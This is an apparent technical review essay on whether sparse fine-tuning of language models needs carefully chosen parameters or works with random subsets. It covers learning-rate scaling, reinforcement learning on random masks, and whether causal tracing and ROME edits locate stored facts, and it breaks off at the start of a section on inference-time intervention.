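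The random subsets averaged 0.930 over the four tasks, and the selection methods averaged between 0.926 and 0.931. One method selected weights by their Fisher score on the task's data. Another selected the weights that moved most in a full fine-tuning run and then retrained only those. The best method divided a weight's Fisher score on the task by one plus its score on general text, to favor weights that matter for the task in particular. It beat random by 0.15 percentage points. After correcting for multiple tests, Ploner and Akbik found that only full fine-tuning and LoRA did significantly better than random.

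The results varied by task. Random subsets were the worst option on SST-2, at 93.4% compared with 93.8% to 94.3% for the selection methods, but the best of the subsets on question classification, at 97.2%. With only five runs per task, selection could still have small advantages on particular tasks, but a large general advantage at this size looks unlikely.

Tuning the learning rate separately for each subset mattered a great deal. On SST-2, the best rate was 0.007 for the random subset and 0.0001 for the subset with the highest Fisher scores, a 70-fold difference. Fisher selection picks weights with large gradients, which need smaller steps. If both subsets had been trained at 0.0001, the Fisher subset would have looked far better than the random one, mostly because of the step size.

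Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared eight selection scores in *Refining Salience-Aware Sparse Fine-Tuning Strategies for Language Models*, including weight magnitude, gradient, SNIP, Fisher information and four others from pruning research. They recommend the plain gradient, which did about as well as the best alternatives and takes less computation than more elaborate scores. None of the eight is a random draw, so comparing them can't show that any of them beats random selection. Some of the scores are also nearly the same, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it looks. For example, Taylor-FO is the square of SNIP, so the two pick identical weights if both use the same averaged gradient.

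Liu and colleagues also report that their gradient method beat LoRA by 22.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is a good reason to consider the method, but it doesn't show that the gradient found the right weights, because LoRA differs from a sparse mask in more than the choice of weights. The missing comparison is with a random mask of the same size and its own learning rate. Mathematics would be a better test for it than the classification tasks on which random masks already do well. They also found that choosing the mask again during training brought no substantial benefit over fixing it at the start, which would be surprising if success depended on having exactly the right weights at each stage.

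### Two cases where selection won

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest advantage for chosen parameters. The researchers wanted to improve Llama-3.1-8B in 12 languages with relatively little training text, such as Maltese, Welsh and Nepali, without harming its other abilities.

Their selection score measures how specific a neuron is to a language. For each neuron, they estimated the probability that it is active on text in each of the 12 languages and divided these probabilities by their sum, to give shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₂. The score is the entropy of the shares:

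*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

A neuron scores log 12 (about 2.48) if it is active equally often in all 12 languages, and log 2 (about 0.69) if it is active equally often in two and never in the others. Gurgurov and colleagues took neurons from the lowest 5% of scores, discarded those that were rarely active, and assigned the rest to the languages in which they were highly active. These sets ranged from 1,150 neurons for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh. They then trained all the weights attached to those neurons, between 0.2% and 1% of the model, on text in the target language. For the random baseline, they trained the same number of neurons, drawn evenly from all layers.

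| Average over 12 languages | Original model | Random neurons | Chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All target-language tests | 29.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| Translation (mean of four tests) | 18.3 | 22.1 | 22.4 |
| General benchmarks | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

The model translated almost as well after training random neurons as after training the chosen ones. More than nine-tenths of the chosen neurons' advantage on the target languages comes from reading comprehension and topic classification, where training random neurons made the model worse. The general benchmarks show the same pattern. Choosing the neurons mostly prevented damage, and only the gain in topic classification suggests it also helped the model learn something new.

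That is a real advantage for anyone who wants to add a language to a model. It probably does not come from one unusual random draw, because the 12 chosen sets differ in size and so the random sets must differ too. But there are two other possible explanations. The chosen neurons are mostly in the upper layers, while the random ones are spread evenly, so training any upper-layer neurons might do less damage. Gurgurov and colleagues also trained the random neurons at the learning rate of their own method, 0.0001, which may have been too high for them. LoRA at the same rate did even more harm, lowering the general average to 56.1. A random arm with the same spread over layers as the chosen neurons, and a learning rate tuned for it, would test both explanations.

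*MechSparse* (2026) also reports that chosen parameters beat random ones, but with larger units. The experiments selected whole attention heads and neuron blocks in Ministral-8B and trained LoRA matrices attached to them, leaving the original weights frozen. The result is therefore about where to attach new parameters, and only indirectly about the existing ones. The main task was to find names in Swahili text and return them, with their types and positions, in JSON, a strict machine-readable format.

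The method scores each component by its causal effect. The experimenters ran the model on a sentence and on a version with a different name in it, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measured how far the probability of the original answer recovered. They kept the components with the largest recovery, giving some extra weight to small groups that worked together.

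| How components were chosen | F1 score, mean of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Causal score | 0.511 | 0.003 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.496 | 0.057 |
| Random | 0.433 | 0.034 |
| Fisher score | 0.338 | 0.045 |

The F1 score combines the share of names found with the share of answers that were right. Choosing components by causal score gave an F1 score 0.079 higher than choosing them at random, with a 95% range of 0.049 to 0.107. Choosing the components with the largest average activation did better still and took a small fraction of the computation. *MechSparse* suggests that this is because much of the F1 score depends on producing the format and type labels correctly, and highly active components handle such routine output. The causal score is meant to find components that respond to the name itself. When only finding the names counted,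 and not labelling their types, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.208 for the causal score and 0.202 for activation.

The Fisher score did worse than random by about 0.095. When Ploner and Akbik trained individual weights, the Fisher subset nearly matched the random one, averaging 0.928 against 0.930. *MechSparse* describes one learning rate for training the adapters. Given the 70-fold difference that Ploner and Akbik found, a poorly suited rate is one possible reason for the 0.095 gap, though LoRA matrices may not need the same adjustment as raw weights.

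The range for the causal score's advantage also barely accounts for luck in the random choice of components. It comes from resampling the 600 test predictions, so it mainly reflects luck in the test sentences. Each arm had three training runs, so the random arm covers at most three different choices of components. Given the standard deviation of 0.034, a typical random mask looks worse than the causal one, but three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often a random mask would match it.

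On English-to-Swahili translation, random, magnitude, activation and causal selection all scored about 11 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and were within 0.3 points of each other. These scores are low, so perhaps none of the models had learned enough for the choice of components to matter.

### Budget, tuning and damage

The number of trained weights explains some of the disagreement between studies. Ploner and Akbik repeated part of their comparison with four different numbers of trained weights, using a multilingual model with 279 million parameters. The scores below are percentages for recognising names in English text.

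| Share of weights trained | Random | Highest Fisher score on the task | Fisher score adjusted for general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 85.9 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| 0.1% | 90.0 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| 1% | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 10% | 91.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

Selection helped clearly at 0.01%, which is about 28,000 weights, and hardly mattered from 0.1% upwards. Ploner and Akbik saw a similar pattern in RoBERTa-base, but the best learning rate for their smallest random subsets was 0.1, the highest they tried, so a higher rate might have closed part of the gap. *MechSparse* reports that when the budget rose from 0.25% to 1%, random components scored 0.600 on the Swahili task, ahead of the 0.583 for components chosen by causal score. That was a single run with a looser prompt, so it is weak evidence for the same pattern.

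The number of trained weights doesn't explain the language result, since 0.2% to 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model is between 14 and 74 million weights, and random masks with far fewer match full fine-tuning elsewhere. The type of unit may matter, because when Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of the weight matrices instead of scattered weights, accuracy was lower and fell faster as the mask shrank. A random set of neurons also consists of whole rows and columns. It is the right baseline for testing whether the language score picked the right neurons, but scattered random weights might be a stronger baseline for someone who only wants the best model.

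The choice of what to measure probably matters more. Most of the evidence for random masks comes from scores on the trained task, while the advantage of training the language neurons is mainly that the model kept more of its other abilities. Selecting parameters does not necessarily protect other abilities, however. Ploner and Akbik tested how well their fine-tuned models could still fill in missing words, after training a small new output network to do this. Accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points after full fine-tuning, 6.8 points after training a random subset and 11.6 points after training the weights with the highest Fisher scores. Random subsets did less damage than Fisher subsets on three of the four tasks, with SST-2 the exception.

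The two selection scores may have had opposite effects because they select for different properties. The Fisher score selects weights to which the output is sensitive, and changing these is likely to disturb other abilities too. The language score selects neurons that are active in few languages, and changing these should disturb less. This explanation is only partly satisfactory, because adjusting the Fisher score for general text should then have helped more than it did. The adjustment reduced the loss only from 11.6 to 11.4 points.

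### A useful method or a location?

A selection method can be worth using even if it hasn't located a capability. If the goal is a good model at a fixed budget, the method is useful if it beats random selection after similar tuning effort. Being easier to tune also counts in its favour. A Fisher subset that works at an ordinary learning rate may be more convenient than a random subset that needs an unusual one, even if both reach the same accuracy. By this standard, the language neurons look useful for adding a language, and average activation looks useful for the Swahili task. The causal score in *MechSparse* is harder to recommend, because computing it took about 1.7 hours on a graphics card, while training and testing each model took 10 to 15 minutes.

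Grafting also has a practical benefit. Panigrahi and colleagues tested QNLI-trained models on SNLI, a different task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The grafted model scored 80.1%, compared with 66.4% after training the same small set of weights from the start. Both methods changed the same weights, so the benefit must come from the values that full fine-tuning gave them.

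Beating random selection isn't enough to show that a skill is located in the chosen parameters. In *MechSparse*, the causal and activation scores both beat random selection, but the two sets chosen had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.26, so they can't both be the one place where the skill belongs. Depth could also explain part of the result, since 65% of the components chosen by activation were in the last third of the layers, compared with 37% of the random ones.

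A sharper test of the language neurons would train one language's neurons on text in another. Gurgurov and colleagues have released neuron sets for more than 100 languages, so one could train the Welsh neurons on Estonian text. If they learned Estonian as well as the Estonian neurons and did as little damage, the score would be selecting neurons that are safe to train, and there would be no reason to say that the Estonian neurons store Estonian.

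## Why can reinforcement learning succeed on a random 1% of parameters?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Developers use the method mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming. Studies disagree about whether the learning takes place in a small special subnetwork or whether almost any small subnetwork would work.

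### A method that seems to change few weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Counting only changes larger than 0.00001, reinforcement learning had changed 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix.

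They then went back to the starting model, froze every weight outside this subnetwork and repeated the training with the same data and settings. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the restricted model scored 72.2% and the model trained with no weights frozen scored 69.8%. The two models also ended up with almost the same weights. About 90% of the weights matched, and all of them matched to within 0.0001.

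Mukherjee and colleagues identified the weights that moved in the full run, but they didn't train a random subset of the same size. Their result therefore doesn't show that other subsets would have done worse, or that the original model contains a special subnetwork for learning to reason. The match in weights is also less surprising than it sounds, because the frozen weights had barely moved in the full run, and freezing them should leave the rest of the run much as it was.

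The measured size of the subnetwork also depends on the tolerance below which a weight change is ignored. In one model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, 81% of weights were unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001 but only 52% at 0.00000001. For other models the tolerance hardly mattered.

Rounding also hides some changes. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 needs roughly 80 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.0001 can change at the first step.

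Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*. They don't attribute all of it to rounding, because the training software accumulates small updates in 32-bit numbers, so repeated updates to a weight in the same direction would eventually become visible. They think training favours certain regions of a given model, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that the share of changed weights grows during training. The figure of 5% to 30% is therefore best read as the share of weights that moved far enough to register.

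### Twenty random masks

Adewuyi and colleagues ran the missing comparison with random masks, though their masks were much smaller. They used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned one with 0.5 billion. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and Alphabet Sort, in which the model sorts a growing list of names over two turns. Each run lasted 100 to 150 steps. In the earlier result for the largest model, nearly all of 20 random 1% masks equalled or beat full training. This result also held for the two smaller models.

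They also tried smaller masks, with five random draws at each size. Performance stayed close to that of full training down to 0.05% of the weights, dropped sharply at 0.01% and collapsed below that. 0.01% is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger one.

Adewuyi and colleagues call their conclusion the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis, after the lottery ticket hypothesis that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and repeated the process. The resulting small network, the "winning ticket", could match the full network when trained alone. Adewuyi and colleagues cite later work on image models in which random subnetworks did worse than these tickets.

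The two hypotheses can both be true because the experiments differ. A lottery ticket has to work with all the other weights deleted, usually starting from random initialisation, whereas a random mask leaves the other 99% of a trained model in place and working. Improving a model that can already solve some of the problems is much easier than building one from a few connections.

The masks' low overlap is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two random 1% masks overlap that little by chance. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that it rules out a single privileged subnetwork, but it rules out only a privileged set of about 1% of the weights that training must use, not a larger one. If a fifth of the weights were privileged, they would make up about a fifth of every random mask, or 3 million weights in the larger model. Half that number was enough in the experiments with smaller masks.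 A sharper test would draw random masks only from the weights that full training leaves unchanged.

The experiments have other limits:

- The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks cover only mathematics and sorting. Harder or more varied tasks may need more trainable weights.
- Training collapsed more often with random masks than with full training, especially with the smallest masks. A developer who can afford only one run should care about this.
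- All runs used the same training seed, so the spread across masks doesn't include ordinary variation between runs.
- The only chosen masks in the paper's appendix are confined to the first layer or to the last layer. A random mask beat both.

The last of these matters most for localisation. Adewuyi and colleagues write that no importance scoring is needed, but their paper includes no mask chosen by Fisher score, gradient or magnitude. In an earlier blog post, *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, Adewuyi (2025) trained the 0.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on Alphabet Sort with a Fisher-chosen 1% mask and with three random 1% masks, and all four matched full training. This is the right comparison, but it covers one small model and one easy task.

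### How much has to be learned

Training can succeed by adjusting far fewer numbers than 15 million random weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K by adjusting 13 numbers, which raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%.

These are not 13 of the model's own weights. Morris and colleagues changed each weight matrix *W* by a formula:

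new *W* = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ

Here *U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and describe its strongest input and output directions. The matrices *P* are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*, which many weight matrices share. Changing one of these numbers changes almost every weight in all the matrices that share it, so adjusting 13 numbers changes billions of weights.

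The number of trained parameters therefore measures how much information training had to specify, here 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits. It doesn't show where the skill is located, because a different set of random matrices would have changed the same weights in a different pattern, still with 13 trained parameters.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. Their second set of experiments, which used a different training set-up, supports this. The untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised that to 91.8%, so much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may have come from learning to answer in the expected form. But that can't explain all of the improvement, because across six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised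 the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well as reinforcement learning. They argue that a written solution contains a lot of detail irrelevant to correctness, and supervised training has to learn all of it. Pass-or-fail marks on four answers carry at most four bits, all about correctness. The results also depend on the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, and small models gained little from tiny updates.

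In 2018 Chunyuan Li and others proposed measuring a task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable directions training needs to get close to full performance. They chose the directions at random across the whole network, so intrinsic dimension measures how many directions are needed rather than which ones. Armen Aghajanyan and others later found that fine-tuned language models have a low intrinsic dimension.

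Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when it trains only parameters that the original model didn't have. Tian, Li and Wang (2026), in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, froze every original weight and trained a small extra attention head and block of neurons in each layer. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 33.3% this way and 34.7% with full training. LoRA reached only 17.7%, although all the methods that train few parameters shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The original model can't have stored its mathematical ability in parts that were added later, so a similar gain from training a few of the original parameters doesn't by itself show that the ability was stored in them.

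### One direction, worked exactly

Training a small number of parameters can be enough if only a few directions in weight space matter for the task. A random subset of parameters can work if each of those directions also involves many weights.

Suppose a model has *d* weights, and the gradient has the same size *a* at each one. For a small step, the loss falls by the sum, over all weights, of gradient times movement. If full training moves every weight by *s* in the direction that lowers the loss, the loss falls by *d* × *a* × *s*.

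Now train only a random subset of *k* weights and move each by *t*. The loss falls by *k* × *a* × *t*. To get the same improvement,

*t* = (*d*/*k*) × *s*

so each trained weight has to move *d*/*k* times as far. The length of a step is the square root of the sum of the squared movements. It is *s*√*d* for the full step and *t*√*k* for the masked one, so the masked step is √(*d*/*k*) times as long. With 1% of the weights, each one moves 100 times as far and the whole step is 10 times as long.

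This implies that the best learning rate should grow in proportion to *d*/*k*, because Adewuyi and colleagues used AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. The table compares this prediction with the rates they used. They used 0.000001 for full training.

| Share of weights trained | Predicted rate | Rate used, 0.5 billion | Rate used, 1.5 billion |
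|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The prediction is right to within a factor of two down to 0.05%, which is as close as one could expect from a coarse search over learning rates. It fails at 0.01%, the size at which performance dropped. A learning rate of 0.01 would move each trained weight by nearly the typical size of a weight at every step, so the assumption of small steps no longer holds. Supervised training also fits the rule. Xu and Zhang's best learning rate for a random 0.001% mask was 50,000 times the rate for full training, compared with the 100,000 times that the rule predicts.

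### When the gradient is concentrated

If all weights have equal gradients, no subset is better than any other of the same size. The choice of subset starts to matter when some weights have much larger gradients than others.

If 10,000 of a model's million weights have equal gradients and the rest have none, a selection method that finds those 10,000 can match full training at the same learning rate. A random mask of 10,000 weights would contain about 100 of them, so each would have to move 100 times as far. The other 9,900 weights in the mask would contribute nothing. In practice their gradients would be small and noisy rather than zero, and AdamW would move them at the same raised learning rate. The random mask might still succeed, but it would need a much higher learning rate and would disturb the model more.

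If only 100 weights mattered, a random 1% mask would miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance that twenty random masks would each include at least one of them is about 1 in 9,000. The results of Adewuyi and colleagues are therefore good evidence against extreme concentration in the models they trained.

Gradients in a real model appear to be concentrated, but less than that. Zhang and colleagues measured Fisher scores in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reported the average over all weights and over the lowest-scoring 99.95%. Those averages imply that the top 0.05% of weights, about 860,000, hold about 80% of the total score. A random 1% mask would contain about 8,600 of these weights.

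This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found such a large advantage for chosen masks when they trained the same model by reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 22.7% and full training reached 56.4%.

| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher scores | Random (mean of two masks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 |
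| 0.5% | 54.0 | 26.4 |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 |

The two random masks of each size scored within about one point of each other, so an unlucky draw can't explain the gap. The learning rate, which was 0.0000005 in every run, probably explains much of it. By the rule above, a random 1% mask at that rate makes about as much progress in 1,000 updates as full training makes in ten. A second experiment fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model for only 20 updates on a stronger model's ratings of its answers, again using one rate for every mask. Random masks of 0.5% and 1% left the average score slightly below its starting point.

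The learning rates in Adewuyi's blog post support this too. Full training used 0.000001, the Fisher mask 0.000005 (5 times as high) and the random masks 0.00005 to 0.0001 (50 to 100 times as high), and the final results were about the same. *SliceFine* makes a similar point about supervised training, where the gradient that reaches a random mask shrinks roughly in line with the mask's size.

So the table from Zhang and colleagues doesn't show that random masks of the same size can't learn the task. A fair comparison would repeat the random runs with learning rates around 0.00005 for masks covering 1% of parameters, and would also tune the Fisher runs. Fisher masks might still win on a harder task or with a smaller budget.

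Zhu and colleagues compared much larger masks by measuring how far a 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs drifted from the original model's during training. When they trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, the outputs changed slowly. The mask that best followed full training excluded weights that were both large and important to those directions, leaving about 70% of the model's weights to train. It followed full training more closely than a random mask that kept the same share of each layer.

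A mask that trains 70% of the parameters needs a learning rate only 1.4 times as high, so step size is unlikely to explain much of its advantage over the random mask. But a random mask may still learn the task without following the same path as full training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best away from a matrix's strongest directions. However, Morris and colleagues succeeded with 13 numbers that act on exactly those directions, so avoiding them can't be essential.

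### The two propositions and their assumptions

Adewuyi and colleagues extend the one-direction argument to many directions using the Fisher matrix *F*, whose entry for weights *i* and *j* is the average of (∂ log *p*/∂*w*ᵢ)(∂ log *p*/∂*w*ⱼ). A weight's Fisher score is its entry on the diagonal. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the model's output distribution shifts by about ½Δᵀ*F*Δ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The eigenvectors of *F* are directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue measures how sensitive the outputs are to a step in that direction.

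The argument has three assumptions:

1. A small number *r* of directions account for nearly all of the total sensitivity.
2. Each direction is spread out: no weight's entry in it is larger than μ/√*d*, where μ is a constant. If the entries are perfectly even, μ is 1.
3. Each training step is small enough for the formula above to hold.

The first proposition, which uses assumptions 1 and 3, is that a permitted update affects the model's outputs almost entirely through the part that lies along the *r* directions. The second adds assumption 2 and says that if *k* is larger than *r*, a random subset of *k* weights can very probably be updated to nearly match the effect of any permitted update to the full model, with an error that shrinks as *k* grows.

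Adewuyi and colleagues estimate *r* at about 44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on Alphabet Sort. They saved the gradient at each of 150 training steps and counted the directions needed to describe most of the variation. But 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, so this method couldn't have given an estimate above 150. It also counts only the directions that one short run used, and the model may be sensitive to more. The assumption that *r* is small is plausible, and the 13-number result supports it, but 44 is not a reliable estimate.

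Mukherjee and colleagues found that the change to each weight matrix has nearly full rank. Such a change can still lie along only a few directions in the space of all weights. Even a single direction in that space assigns a number to every weight, and the numbers that fall in one matrix can easily form a matrix of full rank.

**Spread-out directions.** Adewuyi and colleagues did not measure how spread out the directions are, and they acknowledge that this is hard to verify. The Fisher scores from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. If assumption 2 holds, no weight's Fisher score can exceed μ² times the average score. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.05% of weights have an average score about 1,600 times the overall mean, so μ must be at least about 40.

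That is too much for the guarantee in the paper. Its bound on the error is proportional to

μ² × *r* × √(log(1/δ)/*k*)

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With μ = 40, *r* = 44, δ = 0.05 and a 1% mask of 17 million weights, this comes to about 30, and the guarantee is worthless unless the error is below 1. The idea may survive all the same. A tighter standard argument needs *k* to be of the order of μ² × *r* × log *r*, which is about 270,000 here, and a 1% mask is far larger than that. Both calculations leave out unknown constants and combine measurements from two different models, so they indicate only that directions in real models are far from evenly spread and that a random 1% may be large enough anyway.

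The second proposition is also a poor guide to how small a mask can be. In the smaller model, performance dropped with a mask of about 49,000 weights, over 1,000 times Adewuyi and colleagues' estimate of *r*, although they suggest that the threshold *k* > *r* explains why performance collapses when the mask is too small.

**Small steps.** The third assumption explains the collapse better. In the example with equal gradients, the masked step is the sum of the full step and a sideways step at right angles to it. The sideways step is √(*d*/*k* − 1) times as long as the full step, which is about 10 times at 1% and 100 times at 0.01%. It does nothing for the task, so training succeeds only if the model's outputs are almost insensitive to it. Its effect on the outputs grows with the square of its length, so the effect is about 100 times as large with a 0.01% mask as with a 1% mask. If the mask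 is small enough, this disturbance outweighs the improvement. That would also explain why training collapsed more often with random masks, and most often with the smallest ones.

Sideways movement could harm abilities that the training task doesn't test. Adewuyi and colleagues also expect random masks to cause more forgetting than full reinforcement learning does, because a random mask will include weights that training would normally leave alone. They did not measure forgetting, so for now "matches full training" means only that the model scored as well on the trained task or a closely related one.

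## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is stored?

Many papers use edits to confirm a claim about where a behaviour is stored. In the usual argument, as Wang and Veitch describe it, a researcher uses a heuristic to find a place in the model that may be responsible for a behaviour, records the model's internal activity there, alters it and checks the output. If the output changes as expected, the researcher concludes that the behaviour is stored there. This conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the same change would have been harder to make elsewhere. Two studies tested this premise, one on facts and one on truthfulness, and it failed in both.

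### Causal tracing and locate-then-edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal vectors at every token and layer.
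2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and layer.

The tracing effect is

effect = *P*(right answer, restored run) − *P*(right answer, corrupted run)

In one example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the drop caused by the noise.

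Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They found an effect in the late layers just before the answer, as they expected, and another peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. At that token, the effect came mostly from the blocks of neurons (6.6 percentage points on average) and much less from attention (1.6 points).

They then built an editing method, ROME, that changes one weight matrix *W* in one of these blocks. ROME treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which a vector *k* for the subject retrieves a vector *v* that encodes facts about that subject. It uses gradient descent to find a new vector *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, then uses a formula to adjust *W* so that *Wk* = *v*\* while changing other lookups as little as possible. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit.

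Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last subject token, close to the site tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. But the search for *v*\* only looks for an output from the edited layer that would make the model give the new answer. It doesn't depend on whether that layer stored the old answer, so it could succeed at any layer with enough influence on the model's output.

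### Tracing and editing the same facts

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a false answer at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

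rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing located many facts far from layer 6, for example in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and most other layers showed almost no relationship.

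Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores they could predict. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But scores were above 96% at eight of the nine layers, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects failure at the last layer, and there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test, because layer choice explained only 27.9% of their variance. Tracing added only 2.4 percentage points there, so the weak relationship isn't only a result of near-perfect scores.

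Inserting a false answer may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, some much closer to what tracing does, and three other editing methods. MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. The table shows the variance in the rewrite score that tracing explained beyond layer choice, in percentage points.

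| Editing task | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning one layer | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Insert the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Erase the right answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Strengthen the right answer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Force the right answer when the subject is noisy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

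The maximum of 3.2 points came from the task that most resembles tracing, since both involve recovering the right answer from a noisy subject. Even for that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Looking only at the 74 facts that tracing had placed in a few layers did not help either.

Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by setting activity to zero instead of restoring it, so blaming tracing is probably not enough to defend the idea that edits work best where a fact is stored. Tracing does seem unreliable for single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. This is only a handful of examples, but a storage site shouldn't move when someone rephrases the question. Whatever tracing measures, an edit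 that succeeds at nearly every layer doesn't show which layer stores the fact.

More recent work also suggests that edit success depends more on the layer than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best layer for each fact in three models and compared it with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer was usually almost as good. The gap was largest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text. In GPT-2 XL, the single layer scored 0.83 there, compared with 0.89 for the best layer per fact and 0.69 for layers chosen by causal tracing. In Gemma3-12B, the corresponding scores were 0.85, 0.93 and 0.68. If one layer suits nearly all facts, a successful edit at that layer is weak evidence about where any particular fact was stored.

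Tracing and editing can still agree on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of generating text from left to right. They chose which layers to edit by direct measurement, and the layers where edits worked best overlapped, though not exactly, with the site that tracing found. They edited 500 facts in a batch, so this result doesn't contradict the lack of agreement for individual facts.

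Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to show that early and middle neuron blocks matter for recalling facts, particularly at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. In their view, tracing is a way to find where the model's activity carries information while it processes a prompt, whereas editing is a way to find where an intervention can best change the output. A successful edit may therefore add no support to a conclusion from tracing.

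### Truthfulness in 16 attention heads

Hase and colleagues compared whole layers. Wang and Veitch tested a much narrower claim, based on the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The method uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each attention head, it trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses the head's output to predict whether an answer is true. In the original work on LLaMA-7B, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many did no better than guessing.

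The method selects the heads with the most accurate probes and changes their outputs while the model writes:

new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

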